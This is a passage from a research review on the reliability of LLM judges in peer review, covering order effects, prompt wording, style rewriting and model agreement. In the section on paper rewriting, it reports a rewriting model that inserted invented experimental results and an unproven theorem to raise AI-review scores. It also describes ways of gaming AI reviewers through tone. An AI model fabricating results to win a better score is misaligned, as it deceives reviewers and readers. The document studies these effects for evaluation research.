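Users often put many documents in one prompt to avoid paying for the same instructions each time. The other documents and the verdicts the model has already written can influence its decisions. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models screen abstracts for five reviews, first singly and then in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

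This comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from order. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) separated the effects of a batch's order, an item's position in it, and the other items it contained. They used five small open-weight models and batches of 25 items. Assigning the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harmful comments and short student answers, at least 6.5 percentage points more than trivial changes such as rewording the instruction. Most of the effect came from order and position, not from which items shared the batch.

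As with reruns, overall performance against human labels barely changed. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed.

Xie and Alanwar also show why small changes in a score can affect many decisions. If the underlying scores in two batches follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, and half the items pass, the two decisions on an item differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This probability is 4.5% at a correlation of 0.99 and 14.4% at 0.90.

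Order matters even when the model reads only one document, because a rubric lists its scores and criteria in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rearranged the five score descriptions in a rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each position. Without position bias, a model would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score in the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first.

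When the model scored several criteria at once, their order also affected the scores. On a five-point scale, a criterion's average score typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between the positions where it scored highest and lowest, and by 0.80 in the most extreme case. A conference that moves "originality" from the top of its review form to the bottom could therefore change the originality scores without changing the definition.

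Evidence on the order of sections within a long document is less direct. Hida and colleagues cite work by Liu and others on the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model's performance depends on where information appears in a long text. A model might therefore give less weight to a limitation in the middle of a paper than to the same limitation in the conclusion, but this extrapolates from other tasks.

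### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for order effects in comparisons is to judge each pair in both orders, but this doubles the number of requests and requires a rule for conflicting verdicts. Shibata and Miyamura count such pairs as ties. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which tests whether models can predict which of two papers will get more citations, counts an answer as correct only if it is right in both orders. This is stricter, since random guessing would succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%.

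Randomizing the order requires no extra model runs and stops position bias from consistently favoring the same documents, though it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. Randomization matters for paper rankings built from pairwise comparisons, such as those in *From Replication to Redesign* (2025). In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026), position bias led a model to rank papers partly by their identification numbers, and training it on comparisons reduced the problem. Some rating systems also depend on the order in which they process results. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes this about Elo, which was devised for chess.

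With enough comparisons, randomizing the order within each pair may work almost as well as judging every pair in both orders. Shibata and Miyamura calculated essay scores from thousands of verdicts on randomly ordered pairs. Judging every pair in both orders changed the scores' agreement with human graders (weighted kappa) by −0.006 to +0.026, and the weakest models gained most.

Xu and colleagues averaged each model's scores over ten arrangements of the rubric's score descriptions, which brought the scores closer to human ratings. Averaging over three arrangements gave 70% of this improvement, while averaging over ten runs with the same arrangement gave only 8%. Telling the model to ignore the order made almost no difference to the bias.

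Averaging over different orders is less effective for batches. Xie and Alanwar found that a majority vote over nine orders of the same batch left 52% to 60% of the changes in place, partly because the other items in the batch stayed the same. They recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time. Storing the model's calculations for the shared instructions can avoid most of the extra cost of doing so.

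Scoring documents one at a time removes the effect of their order, but it can make the judgments less accurate. Ebadian and colleagues had models score each proposal on its own from 0 to 100, averaged three runs, and checked whether the sound version scored higher. Accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower than in direct comparisons. Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, probably because it had the most position bias, which scoring one at a time removes. The task favors comparison, since a model that sees both versions can spot the one detail that differs. But the pattern was similar on the school essays, where GPT-4o's weighted kappa with human graders was 0.653 when it compared pairs and 0.509 when it scored each essay directly.

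### Order effects in human reviewers

People's judgments also depend on order. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) asked 240 workers to rate five items one after another, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items got lower scores when they came later, and the best item got somewhat higher ones. The workers apparently avoided extreme scores at first, in case something better or worse came up. A reviewer with a few papers to score might also avoid giving the first one an extreme score.

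Marks can drift over a long series. MacPherson, in *Effects of Order of Judgment on Subjective Evaluation*, found that they rose as the series went on, but that the last three samples tended to be marked down. *Sequential Bias and System-Induced Disparity* (2023) examines whether an online grading platform makes such effects worse by sorting students by surname. Glessmer (2024), on a teaching blog, lists this research under a title that mentions 30 million grading records. According to The Tulane Hullabaloo, a student newspaper, grades differed by up to 0.6 points between students earlier and later in the alphabet. The difference is small for one assignment, but it affects the same students every time if the order never changes.

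Order can influence which papers people review. In *Mitigating Skewed Bidding for Conference Paper Assignment* (2023), participants choosing papers to review favored those near the top of the list.

These studies don't show whether people are more or less sensitive to order than models. They measure average shifts in scores or choices, while most of the model studies count how many verdicts change. For a direct comparison, people would have to judge the same pairs as the models. A person who judged both orders might remember the first verdict, so researchers could give each order to a different randomly chosen group. This would measure the net preference for a position, but not how many of one person's verdicts would change.

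## Rewording the instructions or the document

A tester can also reword a request without changing its meaning. Rewording the instructions shows how much a score depends on who wrote the prompt, and rewording the document shows how much it depends on the author's style. A conference chooses its own prompt, but authors choose how to write their papers, so they can raise their scores without improving their research if the model responds strongly to style.

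### What makes a rewording fair

Two prompts are fair paraphrases if they ask for the same judgment in different words. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task or rubric, material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

One of Messing's own prompts failed this test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average result. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many models' answers ran too long and were cut off. Marking those answers wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) makes the related argument that rigid marking exaggerates how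 sensitive models are to prompts, because it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. The paper covers models that answer questions, but software that misreads a reviewer's score would cause the same problem.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, set a stricter limit. They allow only typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms, and treat a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. This limit suits checking a prompt a conference has already chosen. A conference still choosing between two sensible prompts also needs to know how much the choice affects the results.

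A fair rewording of a document keeps every claim, number and result. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in different styles, and used software to compare each version with the original. Passage-by-passage similarity of meaning averaged at least 0.997 out of 1, and similarity of vocabulary averaged at least 0.992. Average scores from AlignScore, which checks whether the facts in two texts are consistent, ranged from 0.895 to 0.982.

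A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two versions of a document have the same content. The planted flaws in the study by Ebadian and colleagues typically changed only 2% of a proposal's text, so a flawed version could also score as almost identical to the original. People who know the subject would have to compare the versions to catch a change like that.

A reviewer can also pass a paraphrase test by ignoring the document. Reviewer C, for example, would pass because it always gives a 6. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library for testing AI judges, therefore pairs edits that keep the meaning with edits that change it. A good judge's scores should stay the same after the first kind of edit and change after the second.

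### How much the prompt matters

Hatzel and colleagues reviewed their 984 papers with five prompts. For a given model, the standard deviation of the average error against human scores was up to about 0.25 points between prompts and about 0.02 between reruns. A prompt that makes the model stricter shifts many scores in the same direction, so its effect remains in the average, while random changes between runs tend to cancel out.

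The choice of prompt can determine whether a model scores papers more accurately than a rule that gives every paper the same score. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had an average error of 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 across all five prompts, compared with 0.75 for a rule that gives each of those papers a 2.5. No single prompt was best for every model, or even for the same model on both accepted and rejected papers.

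However, these prompts differed in content as well as wording. The shortest just asks for a review and some scores. Another warns that the conference rejects most papers, a third requires whole numbers, and the longest tells the model to act as a strict senior reviewer who is "skeptical by default". People would probably also score differently given such different instructions. The 0.25 points therefore measure the effect of choosing one plausible prompt over another, which is larger than the effect of wording alone.

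*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on 494 pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings and counted how often both prompts in a pair led to the same decision. On judgments of coherence, this share ranged from 39% to 99% across models. On factual accuracy, it was about 63% for all nine, which is more likely to be due to the prompts than to the models. The measure also doesn't correct for chance agreement.

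Choi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a prompt from the quality of the texts. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the properties of exam questions together. Their version gives each text a hidden quality θ and models the probability that it scores k or higher:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here b_k is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring at least k, and a is how sharply scores rise with quality. Each wording of the prompt has its own a and b_k, but a text's quality, θ, is the same under every wording. For each wording, the researchers calculated how much θ varies among texts with the same score. They measure prompt consistency by C_V, the standard deviation of these figures across wordings divided by their mean, and accept values up to 0.10.

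None of the seven models tested met the study's standards on every criterion, even at temperature 0. When rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a C_V of 0.06 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had 0.60. For coherence the order reversed, with 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini. C_V also doesn't detect uniform shifts in scores. If a new wording lowered every score by one point, C_V would stay at 0 because the same texts would still share a score, but a conference with a fixed cutoff would accept fewer papers.

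A prompt that works well for one model may not work for another. When Choi and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to detailed instructions for rating how natural a dialogue sounds, C_V fell from 0.10 to 0.01 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.21 to 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues conclude that models scoring student essays also differ in how they respond to changes in the prompt.

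Messing found a similar pattern when three models judged whether chatbot answers were safe. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, but the combination of wording and model accounted for 12.4%. No wording was much stricter across all three models, but the same wording could make one model stricter and another more lenient. A conference that switches to a new model should therefore test its prompt again.

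Reviewing more documents doesn't reduce this kind of error. In another of Messing's tests, models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one model with one prompt and checked how often they contained the average over three models and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of that one setup.

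### Why a deterministic model can still be unreliable

Setting the temperature to 0 can remove most of the variation between runs, but the verdict may still depend on the wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two models that each choose answer A half the time. The first chooses at random under every prompt, while the second always chooses A under half of the prompts and always chooses B under the rest. Rerunning the second model with the same prompt would suggest that it is perfectly reliable, and only changing the prompt would reveal that its answer depends on the wording.

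Lowering the temperature can turn the first kind of model into something like the second. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model chooses A with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. The formula for temperature in the section on reruns gives these results:

| Temperature | Chooses A, first wording | Chooses A, second wording | Two runs match, same wording | Two runs match, different wordings |
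|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 79% | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0, the model's test-retest reliability is perfect, but its verdict depends on the prompt's wording, only because the two wordings favor different answers. If both favored A, even slightly, a lower temperature would make the verdicts from the two wordings agree more often.

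Feng and colleagues looked for this effect in real models, using 40 pairs of answers, 48 wordings and both orders. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two runs of the same request disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%. The disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

Despite this nearly fivefold rise, single verdicts under different wordings matched more often at temperature 0 (71%, up from 57%), because the loss of random variation outweighed the stronger effect of wording. But rerunning the same prompt can't average out the differences that remain.

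### Telling a rewording effect from rerun noise

Random variation can look like an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues labeled identical requests as different prompts and ran each one twice. The usual calculation attributed 4.1 percentage points of disagreement to wording, although the true figure was zero. After they used the agreement between separate runs to subtract the noise, the estimate was −0.5 points. In another comparison, the same correction changed which of two models seemed more sensitive to the prompt.

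The same problem arises when an author rewords a paper and, for example, its score rises from 5 to 6. To find out how much scores vary without any rewording, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review each of ten papers ten times, scoring them from 1 to 10. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores ranged from 0.48 for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run's score, or 0.68 for GPT-5.5 and 1.75 for Gemini. If the noise is normally distributed, resubmitting the same text would raise the score by a point or more about 7% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 28% with Gemini. The author's one-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the polishing helped, especially if Gemini was the reviewer.

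An effect too small to detect in a single paper can still be clear in a large sample. Over 504 papers, noise would change Gemini's average score difference by only about 1.75 / √504, or 0.08 points, so an average gain of 0.2 points would stand out.

### Rewriting papers to raise their scores

Baumann and colleagues tested whether authors could use a language model to raise their papers' scores from AI reviewers, a practice they call "paper laundering". They gave the rewriting model a paper and its first AI review, and it returned a complete new version for about 25 cents. They tried this on 60 ICLR papers with four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10.

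Rerun noise probably doesn't explain the average gain. If the reviewing models were about as noisy as GPT-5.5, chance would typically change the average over 60 papers by only 0.09 points. Almost all of the 24 combinations of prompts and models also showed a clear gain. Many of the gains and losses on individual papers could still be noise.

It is less clear that style caused the gain. Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as mostly cosmetic, but Hatzel and colleagues object that the prompts did not forbid deeper revisions. The prompts in fact included instructions for the rewriting model to address every weakness in the review, add missing comparisons and method details, and deepen the analysis of the experiments.

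Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented experimental results and another had a new theorem without a proof. The average paper gained about 23 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and about 10 emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust", so the rewriting did not simply make papers sound more certain. The experiment shows that automatic rewriting can raise scores, but it can't show how much of the increase came from style rather than added content.

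Hatzel and colleagues tried to limit the edits. Qwen3.6 reviewed each of their 984 papers and proposed one edit in response, and a second check blocked edits of types that were not allowed. After ten rounds, the researchers compared each paper's score with its first score. As a control, they used the repeated reviews of unedited papers described in the section on reruns.

| Instructions for editing | Score rose | Score fell | Difference |
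|---|---|---|---|
| No edits (control) | 27% | 28% | −1 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% | +14 |
| Based on the prompt by Baumann and colleagues, without requests for new content | 31% | 25% | +5 |
| Any edit, including invented results | 36% | 28% | +7 |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, but also for 27% in the control, which had no edits. Cosmetic editing therefore added about 9 percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose and cut the share whose scores fell by about 6 points. The effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It was larger for rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

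The prompt adapted from Baumann and colleagues had a very small effect, which was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.012) but not at the stricter one Hatzel and colleagues had chosen. This fits their objection that added content caused much of the original gain. But the two experiments also used different models, papers and editing methods, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

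Permission to invent results helped less than cosmetic editing. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training discouraged outright fabrication, or that the reviewer detected contradictions between the new material and the rest of the paper. They also point out that the cosmetic edits often restructured the text, which may have made some papers easier to follow. The same model edited and reviewed the papers, so the edits may also have suited its own preferences and might not help with a different reviewer.

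### Confident and hesitant versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed one aspect of style at a time. They made one pair of versions in English typical of native and non-native speakers, both grammatically correct, and another pair in confident and hesitant styles. In a sample passage, studying an effect "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version and "appears challenging" in the hesitant one. Six models reviewed each version separately.

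Native-sounding English made almost no difference to the scores. For every model, the average scores of the two versions were within about 0.1 points of each other, and no model clearly favored either version. The test could detect such a bias. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to linguistic style, it gave the higher score to the native-sounding version 6.8 times as often as to the other one.

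Confidence had a clearer effect. The table shows the results next to each model's rerun noise.

| Reviewer | Rerun noise (standard deviation) | Average score, confident | Average score, hesitant | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 36% | 27% |
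| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.85 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 55% | 19% |

For every model, the average gap was at most about one standard deviation of rerun noise. Random variation between runs can therefore affect the result for a single paper as much as tone does. But all six models favored confident writing, so the effect is hard to dismiss over many papers.

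With a cutoff of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version but rejected the hesitant one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. For Gemini, the figures were 15.1% and 10.1%. Gemini also changed its decision on 22.0% of papers between the native and non-native versions, split almost evenly between the two directions. Most of Gemini's changed decisions in the confidence test were therefore probably noise, while most of Claude's probably came from the tone.

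Hesitant wording seems to lower the models' scores more than confident wording raises them. All six models scored the hesitant versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 clearly scored the confident versions above the originals. Authors who already write plainly may therefore gain little by sounding more certain. The hesitant versions were unusually cautious, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals.

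So many hedges may change the content as well as the style. A reader could reasonably take "the method may improve accuracy" to mean that the evidence is weaker than for "the method improves accuracy". The hesitant versions had the lowest AlignScore, 0.895. Removing hedging and emphatic expressions before the comparison raised it to 0.935, so these expressions explain part of the difference.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tried other review prompts and found the same preferences. This is compatible with the large effect of prompts in the experiment by Hatzel and colleagues, because a stricter prompt can lower the scores of both versions of a paper without changing which one scores higher.

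### When clearer writing deserves a higher score

A change in score after rewording can be correct. Many review forms include clarity as a criterion, as does the prompt that Baumann and colleagues gave their reviewing models. If an author makes a confusing explanation clearer, the clarity score should rise, and the overall score may reasonably rise too. A model whose scores did not reflect the improvement would be more consistent but less valid.

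Better writing can justify a higher soundness score. If a paper describes its test data too vaguely for a reviewer to tell whether the model saw them in training, a clearer description could remove that doubt without a new experiment. Replacing "suggests" with "demonstrates" gives the reviewer no such information, so the soundness score should stay the same, or fall if the evidence is too weak for the stronger word.

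Separate scores for clarity and soundness make it easier to tell these cases apart. Macharla Vasu and colleagues looked at overall scores and also counted praise and criticism in the written reviews. The confident versions received more favorable comments on presentation, which may be fair, but also on methodology, theory and contribution, which had not changed. The shift in comments on presentation was almost unrelated to the change in scores (r = 0.04), so better presentation is unlikely to explain the higher ratings.

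Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but they reject the argument that rewriting simply improves papers, because in their experiment no person checked the changes and no new research supported them. A reviewer who believes the invented results has a good reason to raise the score, but the higher score can misjudge the actual research.

Human reviewers may also respond to style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and others, which found preliminary evidence that people rate the same research lower when its abstract sounds like it was written by a non-native speaker. The six models showed no clear bias of this kind, but they read full papers instead of abstracts, so the results aren't directly comparable.

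## Agreement between different models

Two models from different companies are the nearest counterpart to two human reviewers, but they may make the same mistakes because companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods. Researchers also usually give every model the same prompt, while an editor may choose one reviewer for the theory and another for the statistics.

In studies that compared models and people on the same documents, the models agreed with each other more than the people did about which documents were better. However, the models often gave the same document very different scores, even when their written criticisms were very similar.

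### Three AI reviewers at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe its review process in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Three models, given the same prompt, each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The organizers had tuned the prompt on past ICLR papers to bring AI scores closer to human ones. A human expert then scored the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 across the three models.

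| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average gap from the human expert, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The scores of two models had an average correlation of 0.48. Correlation doesn't reflect differences in severity, and the models' average scores differed by almost two points. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of one point, the absolute-agreement ICC would be only about 0.25.

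The difference in severity did little harm at this conference because all three models scored every paper. If only one model had scored each paper, with the same cutoff of 4.0, an average paper would have passed with Gemini and fallen 1.7 points short with GPT-5.

Bianchi and colleagues had only one human score per paper, so they couldn't test whether two people would have agreed more. Baumann and colleagues made that comparison by adapting the conference's prompt and having GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers on the same papers. With 60 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the models' correlation is about 0.27 to 0.66, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

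The comparison slightly favors the models because the same two models read every paper, while a different group of people read each one, and differences in severity between people add noise to the human correlation. But in Cortes and Lawrence's statistical model of NeurIPS scores, removing those differences barely changed the correlation. The choice of models probably matters more, since correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66 in the experiment by Leysen and colleagues.

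### Conference abstracts graded by models and people

*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 14 senior researchers at a children's hospital. Each model graded all 160 abstracts submitted to the hospital's research retreat, and two of the researchers graded each abstract. The models and researchers used the same rubric, which had seven criteria and a written description of each score from 1 to 5.

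The ICC among the models ranged from 0.59 for the research objective to 0.87 for the results, and was 0.80 for the average of all criteria. The ICC among people ranged from 0.15 to 0.55. However, the model figures are for an average of three models, while the human figures are for an average of two people. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives the ICC for a single reviewer, shown in the last column.

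| Reviewers | Reported ICC | Number averaged | ICC for a single reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.59 to 0.87 | 3 | 0.32 to 0.69 |
| People | 0.15 to 0.55 | 2 | 0.08 to 0.38 |

The models still agreed more than the people did, and both kinds of ICC count differences in severity as error. The models also differed less in severity than those at Agents4Science. Gemini's scores were 0.42 points higher than the human averages, ChatGPT's were 0.24 higher and Claude's were 0.02 lower. The detailed rubric may have helped, but the documents and model versions were also different.

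Liu and colleagues also treat the narrow spread of each model's scores as a sign of consistency, but this is weak evidence, since reviewer C, who gives every paper a 6, has the narrowest spread possible. The human graders' score distributions varied more partly because each person graded a different set of 1 to 28 abstracts.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Gemini was the most lenient of the three models in both studies, and a newer version was again the most lenient in a third. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with identical instructions. The median score from GPT and Claude was 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. If Gemini had been the only reviewer and the cutoff had been 6, at least half of the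 rejected papers would have passed.

All three models nonetheless scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. A conference could therefore correct much of the difference by subtracting about two points from Gemini's scores. The next section uses essay grades from a dozen models to separate differences in severity from other sources of disagreement.

Two models can be equally severe without agreeing about the papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a Llama and a Qwen model both gave ICLR papers an average score of 7.9, but their scores barely correlated with the human scores (−0.01 and 0.13). GPT-5 gave a lower average, 6.8, and correlated with the human scores at 0.62.

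Instructions can also make a single model strict or lenient. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-OSS-120B review 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers as several "personas", such as a theorist, a critical reviewer inclined to reject and a permissive one inclined to accept. Agreement among the AI reviewers was moderate (κ around 0.5) for the neutral default persona and for a majority vote of the personas, but near zero or negative for the critical and permissive personas. Agreement between the AI reviewers and people had a κ of about 0.1 to 0.2.

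Every persona was the same model, so these kappas measure the effect of the prompt. The values near zero can be explained by personas that gave almost every paper the same verdict, since such a reviewer has a κ near zero with anyone. The conference had rejected 54.5% of these papers, and the critical persona matched its decisions 53.6% of the time, about as often as if it had rejected everything. The permissive persona matched 46.8% of the time, about as often as if it had accepted everything. The low kappas therefore don't show that the personas noticed different strengths and weaknesses.

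### How similar the written reviews are

Baumann and colleagues compared the text of reviews as well as their scores. They converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the 60 ICLR papers, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews.

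Some of this similarity comes from the template both models followed and from stock phrases such as "how does the method handle", which appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews. But when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, the gap widened to 0.835 against 0.658, so the summaries and praise don't account for it. The measure doesn't distinguish reviews that make the same argument from reviews that only discuss the same topic in similar language.

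Across all reviews at ICLR 2026, Baumann and colleagues found that those labeled as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 to each other, compared with 0.467 for the rest. This difference is much smaller, and it comes from reviews of different papers, so it shows that AI reviews are somewhat more uniform in general but not whether they agree about a given paper.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They used the journals' own human reviews and reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a pair as a match if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For example, a criticism that a chart lacks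 error bars doesn't match a criticism of its colors.

By this count, 20.9% of the pairs from two different models matched, compared with 3.4% of the pairs from two different people. The sixfold gap overstates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter. They averaged 4.2 criticisms, with a maximum of five set by the prompt, while the human reviews averaged 8.8.

Even when two reviews agree completely, the share of matching pairs falls as the reviews get longer. Two identical reviews with four distinct criticisms each form 16 pairs, of which 4 match (25%). With nine criticisms each, 9 of 81 pairs match (11%). The average number of matches per criticism is a fairer measure. A model's criticism had about 0.209 × 4.2 = 0.88 matches in another model's review, and a person's had about 0.034 × 8.8 = 0.30 in another person's, so the gap by this measure is roughly threefold.

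Even this may overstate the difference between models and people. The prompt asked the models for only their most important criticisms, in a fixed order of priorities, while people also listed minor points that others were less likely to raise. The figure for people is also imprecise. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and in tests on hand-labeled pairs it wrongly matched 3.2% of the pairs that were different, which is close to the 3.4% of human pairs that truly match. Kim and colleagues corrected for such errors, but the 95% interval for people still runs from 0% to 7.7%, compared with 16.2% to 25.4% for models.

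A model and a human reviewer matched 5.1% of the time, close to the rate for two human reviewers. Replacing one of several human reviewers with a model would therefore keep most of the variety in the criticisms, but replacing all of them would not. Together, the three models commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer commented on, but made 46.3% of the human reviewer's criticisms.

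### Same criticisms, different scores

Baumann and colleagues collected very similarly worded reviews from GPT-5.1 and Claude, but GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's averaged 6.1. The scores correlated at 0.49, which leaves considerable disagreement about individual papers. Two models that agree on a paper's faults can still differ in how much weight they give each fault and how they turn that judgment into a number.

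Suppose two models start every paper at a score of 8. Both detect that paper X lacks a comparison with earlier methods and that paper Y tests too few cases. The first model subtracts 1 point for a missing comparison and 3 for a small test, while the second subtracts 3 for a missing comparison and 1 for a small test.

| | Fault both models find | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
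| Paper X | Missing comparison | 7 | 5 |
| Paper Y | Small test | 5 | 7 |

The models make identical criticisms but rank the papers in opposite orders.

Models seem to have trouble judging how much a fault matters. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to assess the criticisms, and sorted 260 of the scientists' comments on the weaknesses of the AI reviews. In 54 comments, the scientists objected that a model had treated normal practice in the field as a fault. In another 46, they called a model's demands too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper.

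A model's numerical rating can also hide its judgment of a paper. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared models' ratings of ICLR 2026 papers with the percentiles the same models assigned them. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, GPT-6 Astra rated the accepted paper higher 51% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. It gave the accepted paper the higher percentile 72% of the time. Low agreement between two models' ratings may therefore partly reflect how they use the rating scale.

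### When agreement comes from shared errors

Two reviewers have correlated errors if one is more likely to be wrong about a paper when the other is wrong about it. Such errors raise agreement without making either reviewer more accurate.

Suppose two reviewers each make the right decision on 80 of 100 papers. Half the papers deserve acceptance, and each reviewer wrongly accepts as many papers as it wrongly rejects. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the papers. Now suppose they are both wrong on 15 papers instead of 4.

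| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Agreement | 68% | 90% |
| κ | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 80% | 80% |

The second pair looks far more reliable but is no more accurate. It is also less useful to an editor who asks for a third opinion only when two reviewers disagree, because the editor would miss 15 wrong decisions when the reviewers share errors, compared with 4 when their errors are independent.

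In general, if each reviewer has an error rate e and their errors have a correlation φ, then

agreement = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ)

Agreement rises when the reviewers make fewer errors or when they have more errors in common, and the agreement figure alone doesn't show which happened.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging scores. Suppose the papers' true quality has a variance of 1 and each reviewer's error has a variance of 2. If the errors are independent, two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.33, and the average of three reviewers' scores has a correlation of 0.77 with true quality. If half of the error variance is common to all reviewers, the correlation between two reviewers rises to 0.67, but the correlation between the three-reviewer average and true quality falls to 0.65. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a higher reliability for the average when errors are shared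 (0.86) than when they are independent (0.60), because it counts all variance shared by the reviewers as true-score variance.

Baumann and colleagues argue that agreement between AI reviewers is a weakness because models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, whereas people's errors partly cancel out when a conference combines several reviews. People can share biases too, for instance in favor of famous authors, so the argument depends on how much each group's errors overlap.

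As a rough estimate, the correlation between a model and a person should be at least √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26, if models and people all responded to the same underlying quality and otherwise made independent errors. The observed correlation was 0.15. The models therefore seem to share something that they don't share with people, although 60 papers are too few to be sure. It could be a common error, or a real aspect of quality that human reviewers tend to miss.

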